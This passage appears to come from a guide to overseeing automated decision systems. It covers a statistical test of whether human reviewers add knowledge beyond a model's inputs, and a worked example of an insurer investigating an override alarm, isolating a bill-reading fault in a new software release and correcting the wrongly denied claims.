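In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether people add information to a model. They pair cases that have the same recorded inputs, randomly swap the two human decisions in some pairs, and check whether the decisions now fit the outcomes better or worse. They repeat the swap and the check many times. If the people know nothing relevant beyond the recorded inputs, their real decisions should fit no better than the swapped ones.

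One study tested whether doctors knew anything useful that a risk score left out, using 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The score was based on nine facts about each patient. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only two, so the doctors clearly did know something more. Yet a simple rule, admitting anyone who scored above 7, was right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors. The doctors admitted many people unnecessarily, but they also admitted 99% of those who needed it, while the rule admitted only 73%. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy might have wrongly concluded that the doctors knew nothing beyond the score.

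The test is harder for a lender to run, because refused applicants have no outcomes. The lender could ask underwriters to record a prediction for applicants it will approve regardless, such as those in a random approval trial. An insurer could use experts' answers on audited claims as the outcomes. The test doesn't give a catch rate, and a negative result may only mean there were too few matching pairs. It also assumes that the human decision doesn't affect the outcome. Even so, if a lender's underwriters used to pass the test and no longer do, the lender has a good reason to check whether they are still reading the files.

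### After an alarm

An alarm shows that overrides have changed, which doesn't prove that the system has failed, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. If people may be suffering serious harm, however, the firm should restrict the system before investigating.

Suppose the insurer installs a new software release on a Monday morning. Its ten examiners usually make about 26 overrides a day. They make 37 on Monday, 39 on Tuesday and 44 on Wednesday. Only Wednesday's count exceeds the chart's limit of 41.4.

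The insurer first checks whether it has changed which claims it sends for review or who reviews them. The team has reviewed its usual 500 claims a day, with the normal mix of products and the same staff, so adjusting for case mix makes almost no difference.

It then splits the overrides by examiner. Nine of the ten made more than usual, so one unusually strict person can't explain the rise. If only one examiner's overrides had risen, the insurer would have re-read that person's cases first. It also splits them by type of claim and software release:

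| Claims reviewed, Monday to Wednesday | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scans decided by the new release | 50 of 140 | 36% |
| Scans decided by the old release | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| All other claims | 68 of 1,320 | 5% |

The rate for other claims is normal, so the examiners probably haven't become stricter in general. The problem seems to be how the new release handles scans.

Next, a manager reads the reasons for the 50 overrides. In 41 of them, the examiner wrote that a second diagnosis on the bill justified the scan. By Thursday morning the insurer has enough evidence to act, even though it hasn't found the cause. It stops the software from making recommendations on scans and has examiners decide them unaided, but keeps using the software for other claims. The ICO suggests that firms arrange a fallback like this in advance and agree how long they can use it while developers fix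 the fault. If the errors had affected every kind of claim, the insurer would have had to stop the whole system.

To find the cause, engineers rerun a fixed set of 200 old claims with known results. They first use the stored data that the old release extracted from the bills, and all 200 results match. They then start from the original bills, and 18 of the 30 claims with scanned bills change from payment to denial. The rules are therefore working, and the fault must be in how the new release reads the bills. A test set of only extracted data would have missed this fault, much as Allegheny County's check on historical records could have missed its faulty live queries.

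Comparing the inputs confirms this. The field for a second diagnosis was blank on 20% of scan claims before Monday and has been blank on all of them since. The approval scores for scans have also dropped, while those for other claims haven't changed.

The insurer still needs to know how many errors got through. Examiners had agreed with the other 90 scan decisions from the new release. A senior examiner re-reads a random 45 of these and finds 20 wrong, which suggests that about 40 of the 90 are wrong. She also finds that 46 of the 50 overrides were justified. The team caught 46 of about 86 errors, or 53%, reasonably close to the 60% it caught in seeded cases. A random sample of 100 claims that the software paid without review contains four errors, the usual number. If the audit of scans had also found only the usual number of errors, the insurer would have investigated the examiners instead.

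The insurer re-reads the remaining 45 scan decisions, pays the claims it wrongly denied and checks whether it has to report the incident to a regulator. On Friday the engineers install a corrected release, which passes the test on the original bills. The insurer lets the software make recommendations on scans again, starts a separate control chart for scans and adds some of the wrongly denied claims to its seeded cases.
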